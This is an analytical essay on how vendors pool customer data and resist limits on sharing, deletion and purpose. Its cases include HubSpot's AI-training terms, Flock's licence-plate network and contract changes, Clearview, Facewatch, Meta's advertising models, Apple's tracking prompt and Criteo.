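HubSpot uses customers' data for AI training unless they change a setting in their account, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, finds that most large consumer platforms changed their terms to allow AI training without explicitly notifying users, and also typically left the training on by default. Meta gave Europeans a way to opt out only after a public backlash and legal action. Flock, which sells licence plate cameras to American police, has also revised its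 contracts.

Even a customer that reads the notice may not have time to act on it. If Marlow gives 30 days' notice of new terms and the bookshop needs three months to move, the bookshop spends two months under terms it has rejected. During those months, Marlow can train on the bookshop's records.

The Data Act gives businesses some protection against this. It presumes that a term is unfair, and so not binding, if the term lets one company use another's data in a way that seriously harms the other's legitimate interests. It presumes the same of a term that lets a vendor substantially change what data a customer must share, unless the vendor has a valid reason and the customer has a right to leave. If the contract has no end date, the vendor can reserve the right to make such changes if it has a valid reason, gives reasonable notice and lets the customer leave free of charge.

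However, these protections apply only when the customer tried to negotiate the term and could not influence it. A small shop that clicked "accept" without negotiating may not qualify. The right to leave free of charge is also a weak remedy if doing so loses the shop £3,600 a year in pool quality.

### HubSpot's rule for outside developers

Vendors can also stop others from building a rival pool of customer data. Outside developers make products that read HubSpot customers' records through its application programming interface (API). In May 2026 HubSpot banned these developers from using this data to train or improve AI models. HubSpot's *Our Ecosystem Vision for the Agent Era & Updated Developer Terms* (2026) describes two exceptions. A developer can still train a model for a single customer's legitimate use, and the ban does not apply to HubSpot's technology partners in good standing. The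 rule took effect on the day HubSpot announced it, and developers who break it can lose access.

HubSpot says the rule protects customers' trust in the platform and the products connected to it, and does not limit what developers can build. In the same update, HubSpot says customer data belongs to the customer, not to HubSpot or developers. The concern is reasonable, because a small developer with access to 50 companies' sales records could put them all into one model, and the companies might never find out.

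But the rule places an isolation limit on outside developers that HubSpot does not follow itself, since it trains its own models on the data of customers that haven't opted out. The rule also makes it more expensive for customers to leave. Suppose 25 of Marlow's shops used a rival that could read their records only through Marlow's interface. If Marlow had a similar ban, the rival would have to train 25 separate models, and each shop would have 400 mistakes a year instead of the 240 it would have with a shared model. The ban would make the rival's product worth £3,200 a year less to each shop.

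HubSpot may exempt partners because it has more control over them and so trusts them more, or it may be rewarding its allies. If it let any developer pool data with each customer's consent, it would protect trust without keeping rivals out, but its exceptions don't go that far. Customers may still be able to export their records and give them to a rival directly, because the ban concerns data that developers access through the interface.

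Radsch reports that the social network X also restricted the use of its posts for AI training and limited access to its API, while Reddit sold OpenAI and Google access to its data. Radsch considers control over who can use data a source of market power in itself, but acknowledges continuing debate about whether data advantages last, particularly when people use several services at once.

### When a customer stays

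A customer that dislikes new terms stays if

S + Q > D

where S is its switching cost, Q is the pool quality it would lose by moving to the best alternative, and D is how much it dislikes the new terms, all in pounds over the same period. Suppose the bookshop expects to need fraud detection for three years, and moving would cost it £900 in staff time and technical work.

| Best alternative with the old terms | S | Q over three years | The bookshop stays if it dislikes the new terms by less than |
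|---|---|---|---|
| A rival with an equally good pool | £900 | £0 | £300 a year |
| A rival with 25 shops | £900 | £1,200 | £700 a year |
| A model trained on its own records | £900 | £10,800 | £3,900 a year |

Rules on switching charges reduce only S. If £300 of the bookshop's switching cost were a fee and the law abolished it, each limit in the last column would fall by £100 a year. That is a third of the limit if an equally good rival exists, but less than 3% if the bookshop would have to rely on its own records.

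A chain with a million payments a year that shares a pool with 100 small shops can object to the terms more easily than the shops can. If the chain left, extra mistakes would cost it only about 1p per payment, compared with 37p per payment for a small shop that left.

Small changes add up, because D covers everything the customer dislikes about the terms. In the second row, Marlow could make three changes that are each as bad for the bookshop as losing £200 a year, but a fourth would make it leave. A customer that never notices the changes behaves as if D were zero.

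A shop that would pay £50 a year to keep its records out of the pool stays with its provider in every row of the table. It would leave only if there were an equally good rival and switching cost less than £150.

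## Licence plate and face recognition networks

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, rents out cameras that read the licence plates of passing vehicles. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, and its customers included about 6,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 private organisations, according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*. Police departments can search data from one another's cameras, so Flock has a direct interest in how freely its customers share. The drivers its cameras record have no contract with Flock.

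### What a camera records and who can search it

When a vehicle passes, the camera photographs it, and software reads the plate and identifies features such as make and colour. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), the record also includes the date, time and camera's location. The camera sends all this to cloud storage. The system compares the plate with lists of wanted vehicles and missing people, and alerts police to any match.

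Most vehicles match nothing, but the system keeps their records too. In 2025 Flock deleted these records after 30 days by default. Before they were deleted, an officer could search for a plate, or for a description such as a colour and a bumper sticker, and see where and when matching vehicles had passed a camera. Gioino (2026) points out in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* that this is enough to reconstruct where someone drove and how often.

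An agency that uses Flock's cameras can share its licence plate records with a single named agency, which Flock calls one-to-one sharing. It can also join Statewide Lookup, which shares them with participating agencies in the same state, or National Lookup, which does the same across the country. If a thief steals a car in Berkeley, California, and drives it to Nevada, Berkeley's cameras may show only that it left. Police need records from towns along the way to find it, so each agency that joins improves coverage for the others.

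With one-to-one sharing, an agency can give another access to its cameras without getting access in return, because only the agency with the cameras has to agree. The lookup tools are generally reciprocal, so an agency that enrols to search other agencies' cameras also lets them search its own.

Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in National Lookup, according to Jay Stanley's *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (2025). Stanley is an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against these networks. The ACLU's Massachusetts branch found that police there were sharing drivers' movements with a network of 7,000 agencies and organisations. The 75% enrolment rate could mean that departments want the shared data pool, that they accept it as a condition of searching, or that nobody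 looked at the setting.

### Crimes solved and errors shared

In December 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police had a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates but no plate number. They searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed the cameras 14 times since the start of the month. The images showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company and, within a week of the shooting, to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

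The Brown case is good evidence that plate readers help police, but weaker evidence for pooling their data, because a city could run the same search on its own cameras. Sharing probably mattered more in a case that Rankin and Lauer (2026) describe in the Associated Press article *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. Police used Flock to track and arrest a former North Carolina police officer who, according to the authorities, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to bring charges.

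Flock often publishes stories of its cameras finding car thieves and missing elderly people. The company chooses these stories, and they don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway or how many depended on another agency's cameras. Flock could estimate the second number because it logs every search and, from January 2027, will require police to attach a case code to each search.

Pooling records also spreads mistakes. In August 2026 police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint because Flock had alerted them that her car was connected to a homicide. Watford (2026) reports that police in neighbouring Milwaukee no longer wanted the car but had failed to remove the alert. A deletion limit can lower the quality of a lookup pool by removing records that might still be useful, but deleting this alert on time would have improved the product.

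### State laws and the searches that crossed them

Several American states have their own limits on sharing data or cooperating with outside agencies. California's SB 34 prohibits police from sharing plate-reader data with any agency outside the state. Massachusetts bars its police from helping forces elsewhere investigate abortions or gender-affirming care, and Washington restricts cooperation with civil immigration enforcement. Some states also limit how long police can store plate reads. New Hampshire gives police three minutes to delete a read that matches no wanted vehicle, and Virginia gives them 21 days. Pennsylvania lawmakers announced a bill in August 2026 that would regulate storage and access and let people sue over misuse.

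Departments must share their own camera data to search the national pool, which makes a ban on sharing harder on the state's own police. A California department barred from sharing its data nationally would lose access to that search and may then press for an exception.

The city of Mountain View, California, found that its limits on sharing licence plate data had failed for more than a year. The Statewide Lookup setting had been on at 29 of its 30 cameras since installation, without the police department's knowledge, and more than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. A separate nationwide setting had given access to federal agencies, including the Air Force. These details come from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a letter from the civilian oversight body in a nearby city that was considering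 a larger Flock contract. Mountain View's police chief switched off all the cameras on 2 February 2026, and three weeks later the city council voted unanimously to end the contract.

Most of the 600,000 searches probably had nothing to do with Mountain View, because an officer who searches the whole state searches every participating camera at once. This also means that breaching an isolation limit takes little effort once the setting is on.

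In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state audited Flock and found that it had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data through National Lookup. That finding concerns Flock's own conduct, whereas other failures also involved customers.

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, draws on Flock search logs that researchers obtained from Washington police under public records law. At least eight agencies had deliberately given the US Border Patrol access to their cameras through one-to-one sharing at some point in 2025. The logs also contained Border Patrol searches at ten more police departments that had not explicitly authorised them. Some local officers had also run searches on behalf of immigration agents.

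The 18 agencies are more than a fifth of the 80 or so public agencies that reportedly use Flock in the state. The true number could be higher, because the logs didn't always agree with other documents. Several agencies also refused to release their logs, arguing that the logs were not public records because the agencies had never looked at them. By their own account, these agencies had not used the logs to check whether their limits on data sharing were working.

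The contract can also weaken a customer's settings. Stanley reports that one standard Flock agreement gave the company a perpetual licence to disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes", even if the agency let only its own officers access it. Boston's police department negotiated the clause away, as other departments could have done if they had noticed it.

In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock Safety's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded to the immigration searches and promised to correct the record where the company had "inadvertently provided incomplete information". In August 2025 Flock removed federal organisations from the statewide and national tools, and in January 2026 it gave agencies a single switch to turn off all federal sharing.

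### Incentive or carelessness

The Berkeley board blames Flock's business model, arguing that the product's value depends on sharing between jurisdictions and that Flock has therefore made sharing easy and repeatedly switched it on without telling customers. It also points to a clause that lets Flock update its platform without asking customers in order to maintain its "competitive strength".

In Mountain View, Illinois and Washington, the errors all let more agencies search, which supports the board's view. If carelessness were the only cause, some departments should also have found sharing switched off when they wanted it on. But those departments would probably just have changed the setting, and no newspaper would have reported it, so the public record would contain more cases of oversharing either way.

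Other failures look more like carelessness than a result of network effects. In January 2026, security researchers found 67 Flock cameras streaming to the open internet without passwords, which helped no customer and embarrassed the company. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, and the police learned of this from a resident. Flock had little to gain from this, since one camera adds almost nothing to a network of 120,000.

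Many departments also want to pool their data. The eight Washington agencies chose to open their cameras to the Border Patrol, and California's attorney general has sued the city of El Cajon, not Flock, for sharing plate data with federal agencies. The strongest evidence of pressure on the vendor is from Mountain View, where data sharing was turned on in violation of the customer's policy and state law. But that evidence is a default setting that favoured sharing, and the board's letter does not show why Flock chose it.

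### How the contract changed

Between July 2025 and August 2026, Flock revised its standard terms at least three times.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | Belongs to the customer | Excluded from the data the customer owns | Belongs to the customer | Flock announced no change |
| Flock's use of customer data | As necessary to provide the service | As necessary to provide the service | To provide the service and to "support and improve" Flock's products | Flock announced no change |
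| Training | Allowed on anonymised data | Allowed on a small fraction of images, without identifying information | No separate rule | Flock announced no separate rule |
| Use after the contract ends | Perpetual for anonymised data | Licence to customer data not perpetual | Perpetual for all customer data | Clearer deletion duties |
| Promise not to sell customer data | Included | Included | Removed | Restored |

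The July version of Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) allowed the company to anonymise customers' data and train machine learning systems on it. The company could also use and distribute the anonymised data for other Flock products, with no end date. The Berkeley board objected to the same clause in the contract offered to its city in March 2026, arguing that a plate scan combined with a place and a time is easy to trace to a person.

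The December terms are known mainly through H.C. van Pelt's *Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further* and a later article. Van Pelt is not a lawyer and writes for HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website critical of the company. The new terms excluded raw footage from the data that customers own. But in a new section on training, Flock promised to strip images of identifying information, store them separately, never sell or share them, and use them only to improve its services through machine learning.

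New order forms also referred customers to terms on Flock's website instead of attaching a contract. Van Pelt warns that a city that signs a new form, even for a camera repair, may replace protections it negotiated earlier. Flock disagrees. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, writes in *Building on Trust* (2026) that updates to the online terms don't alter negotiated contracts. This only partly addresses van Pelt's concern, which is that signing the form would itself replace the negotiated contract.

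In February 2026 Flock returned ownership of footage to its customers but took a wider licence to use it. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (Van Pelt, 2026) shows that Flock also removed the section on training, along with its safeguards. Flock could now use all customer data, including plate numbers and locations, to "support and improve" its products in perpetuity. The licence is broad, but Van Pelt overstates it by describing it as a licence to use the data for anything, since the clause is still limited to Flock's services.

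A day after publishing the change, Flock Safety defended it in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026). The company says the perpetual licence is standard in the software industry. Because it serves many customers over time, it argues, its right to use data to improve services "must extend beyond the duration of a single customer's contract". It denies that the revision expanded its rights and says it removed the promise not to sell data only because the promise was redundant.

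Stanley objects that Flock could keep using records of drivers after a town had left and lost access to them. Van Pelt asks why improving a product requires this.

Flock's reason makes sense for a trained model, which the company might otherwise have to retrain whenever a customer left. But a narrower clause would solve this problem by letting Flock keep its models while requiring it to delete the images. The December section came closer to such a clause.

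The denial is harder to accept, because the perpetual right covered only anonymised data in July but covered everything in February. Flock may not have changed its practice. Its November 2025 policy put the images used for machine learning at less than 1% of the total, stripped of metadata and identifying information. But customers lost the contractual promises that would have let them hold Flock to that practice.

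On 21 August 2026 Flock revised the terms again. It restored the promise not to sell data, classed customer data as confidential, and made unauthorised sharing a presumed breach of contract. It also clarified its duty to delete data after a contract ends and gave up its power to disclose data to a government agency when there is a risk of imminent harm. Haley doesn't mention the licence to "support and improve" products among the most important changes. A company trying to win back trust would probably have announced its removal, so the licence most likely survives, although the new deletion terms may narrow it.

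Gioino reports that the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found a Flock contract that let the company keep data for five years and use it for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion", a phrase that has been widely repeated. In the July 2025 terms, however, similar words apply to Flock's own software and intellectual property and give it no such right over customers' records.

### From thirty days to seven

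On 13 August 2026 Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. It had earlier advertised the 30-day period as "setting a new standard in the industry", so the company has long treated deletion as something customers want.

Flock justified the cut with its own usage data. The ACLU (2026) quotes the company as saying that about 90% of all searches happen within a week of the data's collection. The Next Web reports a narrower claim, that officers finish within a week more than 90% of the searches they make without a full plate. The shorter period removes 23 of 30 days of records, or 77%, and under either claim affects about a tenth of the searches it covers.

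Those searches may matter more than might be expected from their number. A detective working on a murder may need to go back weeks, while an officer looking for a car stolen last night searches recent records. At Brown, police used records that were almost two weeks old by the day of the shooting, though they might have found the car with recent records alone.

Agencies can use a new feature called Evidence Mode to keep records longer for an active case. The ACLU considers the shorter retention period a possible improvement but wants 48 hours, and it doubts that Evidence Mode will be as narrow as it sounds. If an officer searches for grey Nissans and gets 400 results, the feature could save only the car the officer selects and let the other 399 records be deleted within a week, or it could save every result, in which case Flock would keep the movements of 399 drivers whom nobody suspects.

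According to the statement the ACLU quotes, data is preserved "when a search is tied to a case number". Flock is making case codes compulsory for police searches, except in emergencies. Read literally, the two rules together would preserve data from nearly every search. But Watford and The Next Web both describe a feature that lets detectives choose specific data to save, which would avoid that outcome.

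The seven-day period is also only a recommendation. It doesn't apply automatically to existing customers, and Langley has said that Flock now rarely adds new cities. Since few customers change a default, many of the 6,000 police agencies may stay at 30 days. Flock does offer free Evidence Mode to customers that adopt the shorter period, which gives them some reason to switch. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the cut "window dressing" because police departments still decide.

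Britain's public plate-reading network has about 12,700 cameras and collects roughly 60 million reads a day. Police keep the records for 12 months, 52 times Flock's new default, even though no vendor in the system earns more when police forces pool their data. Police want long histories for their own reasons, so long storage by itself is poor evidence of commercial pressure.

### Limits on why police search

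Flock's purpose limits have been weaker than its rules on storage. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of using the cameras for private reasons, often to follow a current or former partner. One Florida officer allegedly ran more than 700 searches for his estranged wife's car. In Texas, police searched the whole national network and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said police feared for the woman's safety, but documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed they had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her.

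In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool to block searches that gave an impermissible reason. The ACLU found that officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which prevents nonsense entries, but officers can still select a false reason. Its newest filter lets a city accept outside searches for stolen cars and refuse those for immigration enforcement, but it also relies on officers selecting the true reason.

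Flock gains nothing when an officer uses its network to stalk his wife, and it loses customers over such cases. But checks can also slow honest searches. Langley told Engadget that he had resisted making case codes compulsory and had come to believe that "we got this one wrong". A tool that flags abnormal searches can work without slowing anyone down. Savannah's police department used it to identify six employees, whom it fired, and Flock will require all police customers to adopt it by the end of 2026.

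### How strong the pressure looks

Flock most readily accepted the limits that did it the least harm. Deleting records after a week affects about a tenth of searches, whereas leaving an agency out of the pool affects every search for a car that might have passed that agency's cameras. Flock has kept its statewide and national tools and added filters and switches to them, so a customer that does nothing keeps sharing under its existing settings. We would expect this pattern if coverage drives the company's behaviour.

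The improvement licence fits the theory less well. Flock trains on less than 1% of images, so losing one town's images would make almost no difference to how well its software reads plates. A broad licence is easy for the company to ask for and may be useful for future products, and these reasons explain the licence about as well as a need for the data does.

Customers have pushed back with some success. More than 50 agencies or communities cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026, according to the campaign group DeFlock. That is under 1% of Flock's customers, and its annual revenue rate rose from $300 million to $500 million between January and June, so lost fees alone probably didn't force the August changes. Flock also faced bills in Congress and state legislatures, and bad publicity that could have led more customers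 to cancel.

Leaving Flock can be difficult for a city. The contract offered to Berkeley had no right to terminate for convenience, so the city could leave early only if Flock seriously breached it and failed to fix the problem within 30 days. Flock's February terms also barred cities from leaving for lack of funding if the shortfall came from a discretionary budget decision. The August terms removed that restriction, which suggests that Flock's customers were not fully locked in.

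Stanley (2026) warns in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* that replacing Flock with a competitor won't necessarily protect drivers. If the pressure against data limits comes from the value of pooling customers' data, any rival that builds a shared pool will face it too. The ACLU puts more weight on investors, arguing that nearly $1 billion of venture capital has committed Flock to a model that trades privacy for profit. Both explanations could be true, and Flock's behaviour so far doesn't show which matters more.

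### Clearview AI's single database

Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, built its database without its customers' help by copying billions of photographs from public websites and turning each face into a set of measurements. Every client searches the same database. A police officer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared.

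Clearview has little or no cross-customer network effect. Its photographs come from the web, so the other police forces gain almost nothing when a new one joins. A limit that isolated clients' data from one another would barely affect it, but a rule requiring it to delete people's photographs would threaten the whole product.

Regulators have tried to impose such a rule on Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the European Union and has disputed the regulators' authority. Britain's data protection regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that decision in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British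 data protection law could apply and sent the case back.

American cases have produced more concrete results. In 2022 Clearview settled an ACLU lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class action settlement that gives people in the database a claim to a 23% stake in the company. This remedy is awkward because people who objected to being in the database now gain if it becomes more valuable.

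Clearview has resisted deletion as hard as any company with a network effect would. A company may resist a data limit only because it needs the data, so its resistance doesn't show that customers' data improve each other's service.

### Facewatch's local watchlists

Unlike Clearview's database, Facewatch's watchlist comes from its customers' own reports. But Facewatch has accepted limits that Flock has not. It keeps no face measurements of unmatched shoppers, while Flock keeps a record of every passing car for days or weeks.

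The difference comes partly from what the customers need. A shop wants a warning when a known suspect walks in, so it has no use for the faces of everybody else. Police often learn which car they should have been watching only after a crime, so they need a record of cars that looked innocent at the time. A ban on storing unmatched records would not hurt Facewatch but would leave Flock with little beyond live alerts.

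A rule like Facewatch's from 2022, which allowed sharing only with nearby shops, would hurt Flock far more than it hurt Facewatch, because a stolen car can travel eight miles in ten minutes.

Pressure on Facewatch is more likely to affect who goes on the list, since a lower threshold for reporting produces more entries and more alerts for every shop. During an investigation by Britain's data protection regulator that closed in 2023, Facewatch agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, and to keep vulnerable people off the list.

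## Advertising systems that learn across advertisers

Advertising platforms such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram run learning pools. They train models on the records they collect and mostly keep those records to themselves, whereas Flock and Facewatch pass records from one customer to another. The platforms' customers are the businesses that buy ads, and the data subjects are the people who see the ads and sometimes buy something.

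### How one shop's sales improve another shop's ads

Suppose the shoe shop advertises on Facebook and cares more about sales than visits. Facebook can see who clicks on the ad, but the sale happens on the shop's website. The shop therefore installs a pixel, a few lines of code that tell Meta when someone views a page or buys something. A shop with its own app can do the same with a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component built into the app. This is called conversion tracking, where a conversion is the action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase. Conversion tracking strains the purpose limit, since the shopper gave the shop a name and address to get shoes delivered.

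Meta then matches the sale to a Facebook account, for example through a cookie or the email address the shopper entered at checkout. It adds the purchase to its data on what that person has watched, clicked and liked on Meta's services. This strains the purpose limit further, because the sale is now part of a profile that helps other advertisers.

People often buy days after seeing an ad. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that advertisers therefore choose an attribution window, the period in which a sale counts as a result of the ad. Meta needs a record of who saw the ad until the window closes. If the window were seven days but Meta had to delete those records after one, every later sale would look as if no ad had led to it.

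The platform now has millions of examples of ads that did or did not lead to a sale, and can train a model on all of them. *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics* (2021) describes how the Chinese messaging app WeChat does this ("Meta" refers to a training method, not the company). An advertiser supplies a starting list of people, and WeChat looks for others like them. Once a day, it trains a general model on the lists and results of every campaign, then adapts a copy to each campaign in about five minutes. No advertiser sees another's list, so an isolation limit would stop the general model only if it banned using one advertiser's data to benefit another.

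The platform then uses the predictions to sell ad space. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's predicted probabilities affect both which ad wins a space and what the advertiser pays. If the shoe shop will pay £20 for a sale and one viewer in 1,000 buys, showing the ad once is worth 2p to the shop. If the model can find viewers among whom four in 1,000 buy, it is worth 8p. A rival shoe shop that opened last week gets predictions from the same system, which has learned partly from the first shop's sales.

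The first shop still has little reason to hold back its reports. Removing the pixel would make its own ads worse, while its rivals would hardly notice the loss of one shop's data. This works much like a reciprocity rule, although a shop that reports nothing can still buy ads aimed at people likely to click.

### What the Meta experiment measured

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) tested what advertisers lose when Meta stops using purchase reports to choose an ad's audience. They ran an experiment inside 70,909 live campaigns for one week in autumn 2021. In each campaign they set aside two groups, each with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. Meta aimed the ads at people it expected to buy in one group and at people it expected to click in the other. A click is the closest thing to a sale that Meta can see on its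 own services.

In both groups, the researchers withheld the ad from a random tenth of the people to find out how many would have bought anyway. For example, if 90 of the 9,000 people who could see an ad bought the product, and so did 6 of the 1,000 who could not, then about 54 of the 90 would have bought without the ad, and the ad brought in about 36 customers.

The table shows the median results. Small advertisers are the half that had spent less on Meta's ads in the previous eight weeks (under about $13,500).

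| | Customers won per $1,000, aiming at purchases | Customers lost per $1,000 by aiming at clicks | Cost of winning a customer | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advertisers | 26.2 | 6.2 | $38.16 → $49.93 | 31% |
| Small advertisers | 80.9 | 17.6 | $12.37 → $15.82 | 28% |
| Large advertisers | 13.5 | 3.8 | $74.06 → $103.03 | 39% |

A campaign with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would win 25 customers if it aimed its ads at clicks, compared with 33 if it aimed them at purchases. About 90% of campaigns did worse when they aimed at clicks. The others may have done better because purchase predictions sometimes pick out people who were going to buy anyway. Six months later, the cost per customer still buying was 37% higher for the ads aimed at clicks.

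The estimates depend on the statistical method. The typical campaign had only seven buyers among the people who could see its purchase-aimed ads, so Wernerfelt and colleagues combined the noisy results to estimate the distribution of true effects. Using the raw medians instead would have given a 55% rise in cost. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its findings.

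The experiment also left some off-site data in Meta's system. The model that predicted clicks could still use information from pixels, so losing all off-site data would probably cost advertisers more. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about pooling. Both groups benefited from other advertisers' data, and the 31% mixes the value of a shop's own sales reports with the value of everyone else's.

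The result also describes what happens when one advertiser switches and the others don't. If every advertiser lost purchase reports at once, ad prices might fall, or platforms might find other ways to target ads.

### Data flows between companies' apps

Meta's pixel and SDK send data only to Meta, but other companies make SDKs that collect data from many apps, build a profile of each person and send useful signals back to the apps' owners. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data as a Networked Asset*, examined the apps of 1,031 public companies, which together hold more than 60% of the assets in a standard database of listed firms. They treated two companies as connected if their apps contained the same data-analytics SDKs, and more closely connected the more SDKs they shared.

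Connected companies tended to do well or badly at the same time, and this link was more than twice as strong as the one between companies that sell similar products. When hackers attacked one company, the companies connected to it suffered more than unconnected ones. Connected companies also made similar choices about whether to charge for features or give them away to attract users.

Bian and colleagues inferred data sharing from the SDKs that companies had in common and did not observe it directly. Companies that choose the same SDKs may also be alike in other ways. The best evidence that these similarities don't explain the findings comes from Apple's tracking prompt, which restricted data sharing in 2021 without changing what the companies sold. After the prompt, connected companies' results moved together less. But the pandemic was disrupting the same industries at the time, so it could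 have caused some of the change.

They also estimated how much Meta's data adds to other companies' value. In their model, removing Meta from the network before the prompt would have reduced the total value of the companies in it, Meta included, by 2.5 times Meta's own value. After the prompt, the loss would have been 1.2 times Meta's value. These numbers depend heavily on the model, but they suggest that Apple's limit removed much of the benefit companies got from one another's data.

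### Larger models and longer histories

Meta once trained hundreds of separate advertising models, each for a narrow purpose such as winning clicks in one part of Instagram. Meta (2023) announced a replacement called Lattice, which learns from thousands of data sources and which Meta said it had designed for a market where it has "less granular data". Luo and colleagues call the old separation of datasets an artificial barrier to sharing knowledge. They report that Lattice raised the conversion rate by 6% and the main revenue measures by 10%. The datasets it merges belong to different Meta products and ad formats, so these gains are evidence for pooling across Meta's services more than across advertisers.

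In 2025 Meta introduced the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, a large model that helps train hundreds of smaller ones. The smaller models choose the ads because GEM would be too slow to do so. Meta (2025) says GEM increased conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of that year. It learns from people's reactions to ads and ordinary posts, and it can use what someone does with video ads on Instagram to predict what they will do on Facebook. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM had trillions of parameters by August 2026, and the computing used to train it had quadrupled in a year.

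Xiong and colleagues gave such a model the last 500 to 5,000 things a person had done and found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved its accuracy by about the same amount. Longer histories were one of the main sources of improvement. Their system processes the long history in advance and combines it with recent activity when an ad space becomes available. They report that it increased conversions by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and short videos.

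A better algorithm can reduce a vendor's need for data, as it did in speech recognition, but Meta's larger models get more out of old records than smaller ones could. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that a mix of views, clicks and purchases works better than a history of one kind of action, and that the gains show no sign of levelling off. A deletion limit that erased old activity would therefore hurt Meta more today than it would have a few years ago.

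All of these results come from Meta, and they reflect the combined effect of better design, more computing and more data. None of the papers compares a model trained on every advertiser's reports with one trained on reports from fewer advertisers.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If a user chooses "Ask App Not to Track", the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that had let platforms match a purchase in one app to an account in another. The prompt is in effect a purpose limit that applies unless the user opts in, and it interrupts learning across advertisers by preventing this matching.

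Wernerfelt and colleagues note that analysts estimated the large advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined market value after the change. In February 2022, Meta told investors to expect about $10 billion less revenue that year because of the change.

Platforms then looked for other ways to learn about purchases. Meta and TikTok opened shops inside their own apps, where they can see sales directly. Meta also encouraged advertisers to send sales data from their own servers through its Conversions API, which does not depend on the phone's identifier. Tealium's *Stop Optimizing Ads Start Optimizing Data* (2026), a slide deck from a company that sells customer-data software, recommends that advertisers upload in-store sales daily and send none older than three days. Apple's written rules also forbid apps from using an email address to track someone who has refused tracking,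 but Apple cannot see what two companies' servers send each other.

The platforms rebuilt the flow of data after losing part of it, as one would expect under structural pressure. Meta's work on Lattice suggests that it also responded by getting more out of the data it still had.

Apple has its own interests, because it also sells advertising and shows a different prompt for its own apps. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of the tracking prompt but found that the way Apple introduced it was neither necessary nor proportionate and especially hurt small app publishers.

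### Criteo's undeleted records

Criteo, a French advertising company, shows people ads for products they have looked at on other websites. In June 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined it €40 million. Websites that worked with Criteo placed its cookies in visitors' browsers, and Criteo had not checked whether those sites had obtained consent. It held data on about 370 million identifiers across the European Union.

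The CNIL also found that when people withdrew their consent or asked Criteo to erase their data, Criteo stopped showing them personalised ads but kept the identifier it had given them and the browsing records attached to it. People could see that the ads had stopped but had no way to check whether Criteo had deleted the records.

In explaining the fine, the CNIL noted that Criteo's business depends on processing enormous amounts of data, and that covering people without proof of their consent had increased its reach and so its revenue. This is close to the claim about structural pressure. But Criteo could have kept the old records because nobody had built a proper deletion system, and the ruling does not establish which explanation is right.

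### The German case and the Digital Markets Act

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop adding data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites to people's Facebook accounts without their voluntary consent. It argued that people could not freely accept these terms from a dominant company. Facebook challenged the order, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

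The court ruled in July 2023 that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken data protection law. It also held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as necessary to its contract with users, or by its own legitimate interests without their consent. Users must be able to refuse and still use the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The court doubted that improving the product could justify processing on this scale, which weakens a usual argument for an improvement licence. In October 2024, after giving users settings to keep its services and outside data separate, Meta withdrew its appeal and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case.

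Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law, has applied a similar rule to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They need a user's consent to combine personal data from a main service with data from their other services or from other companies. If the user refuses, they must wait a year before asking again.

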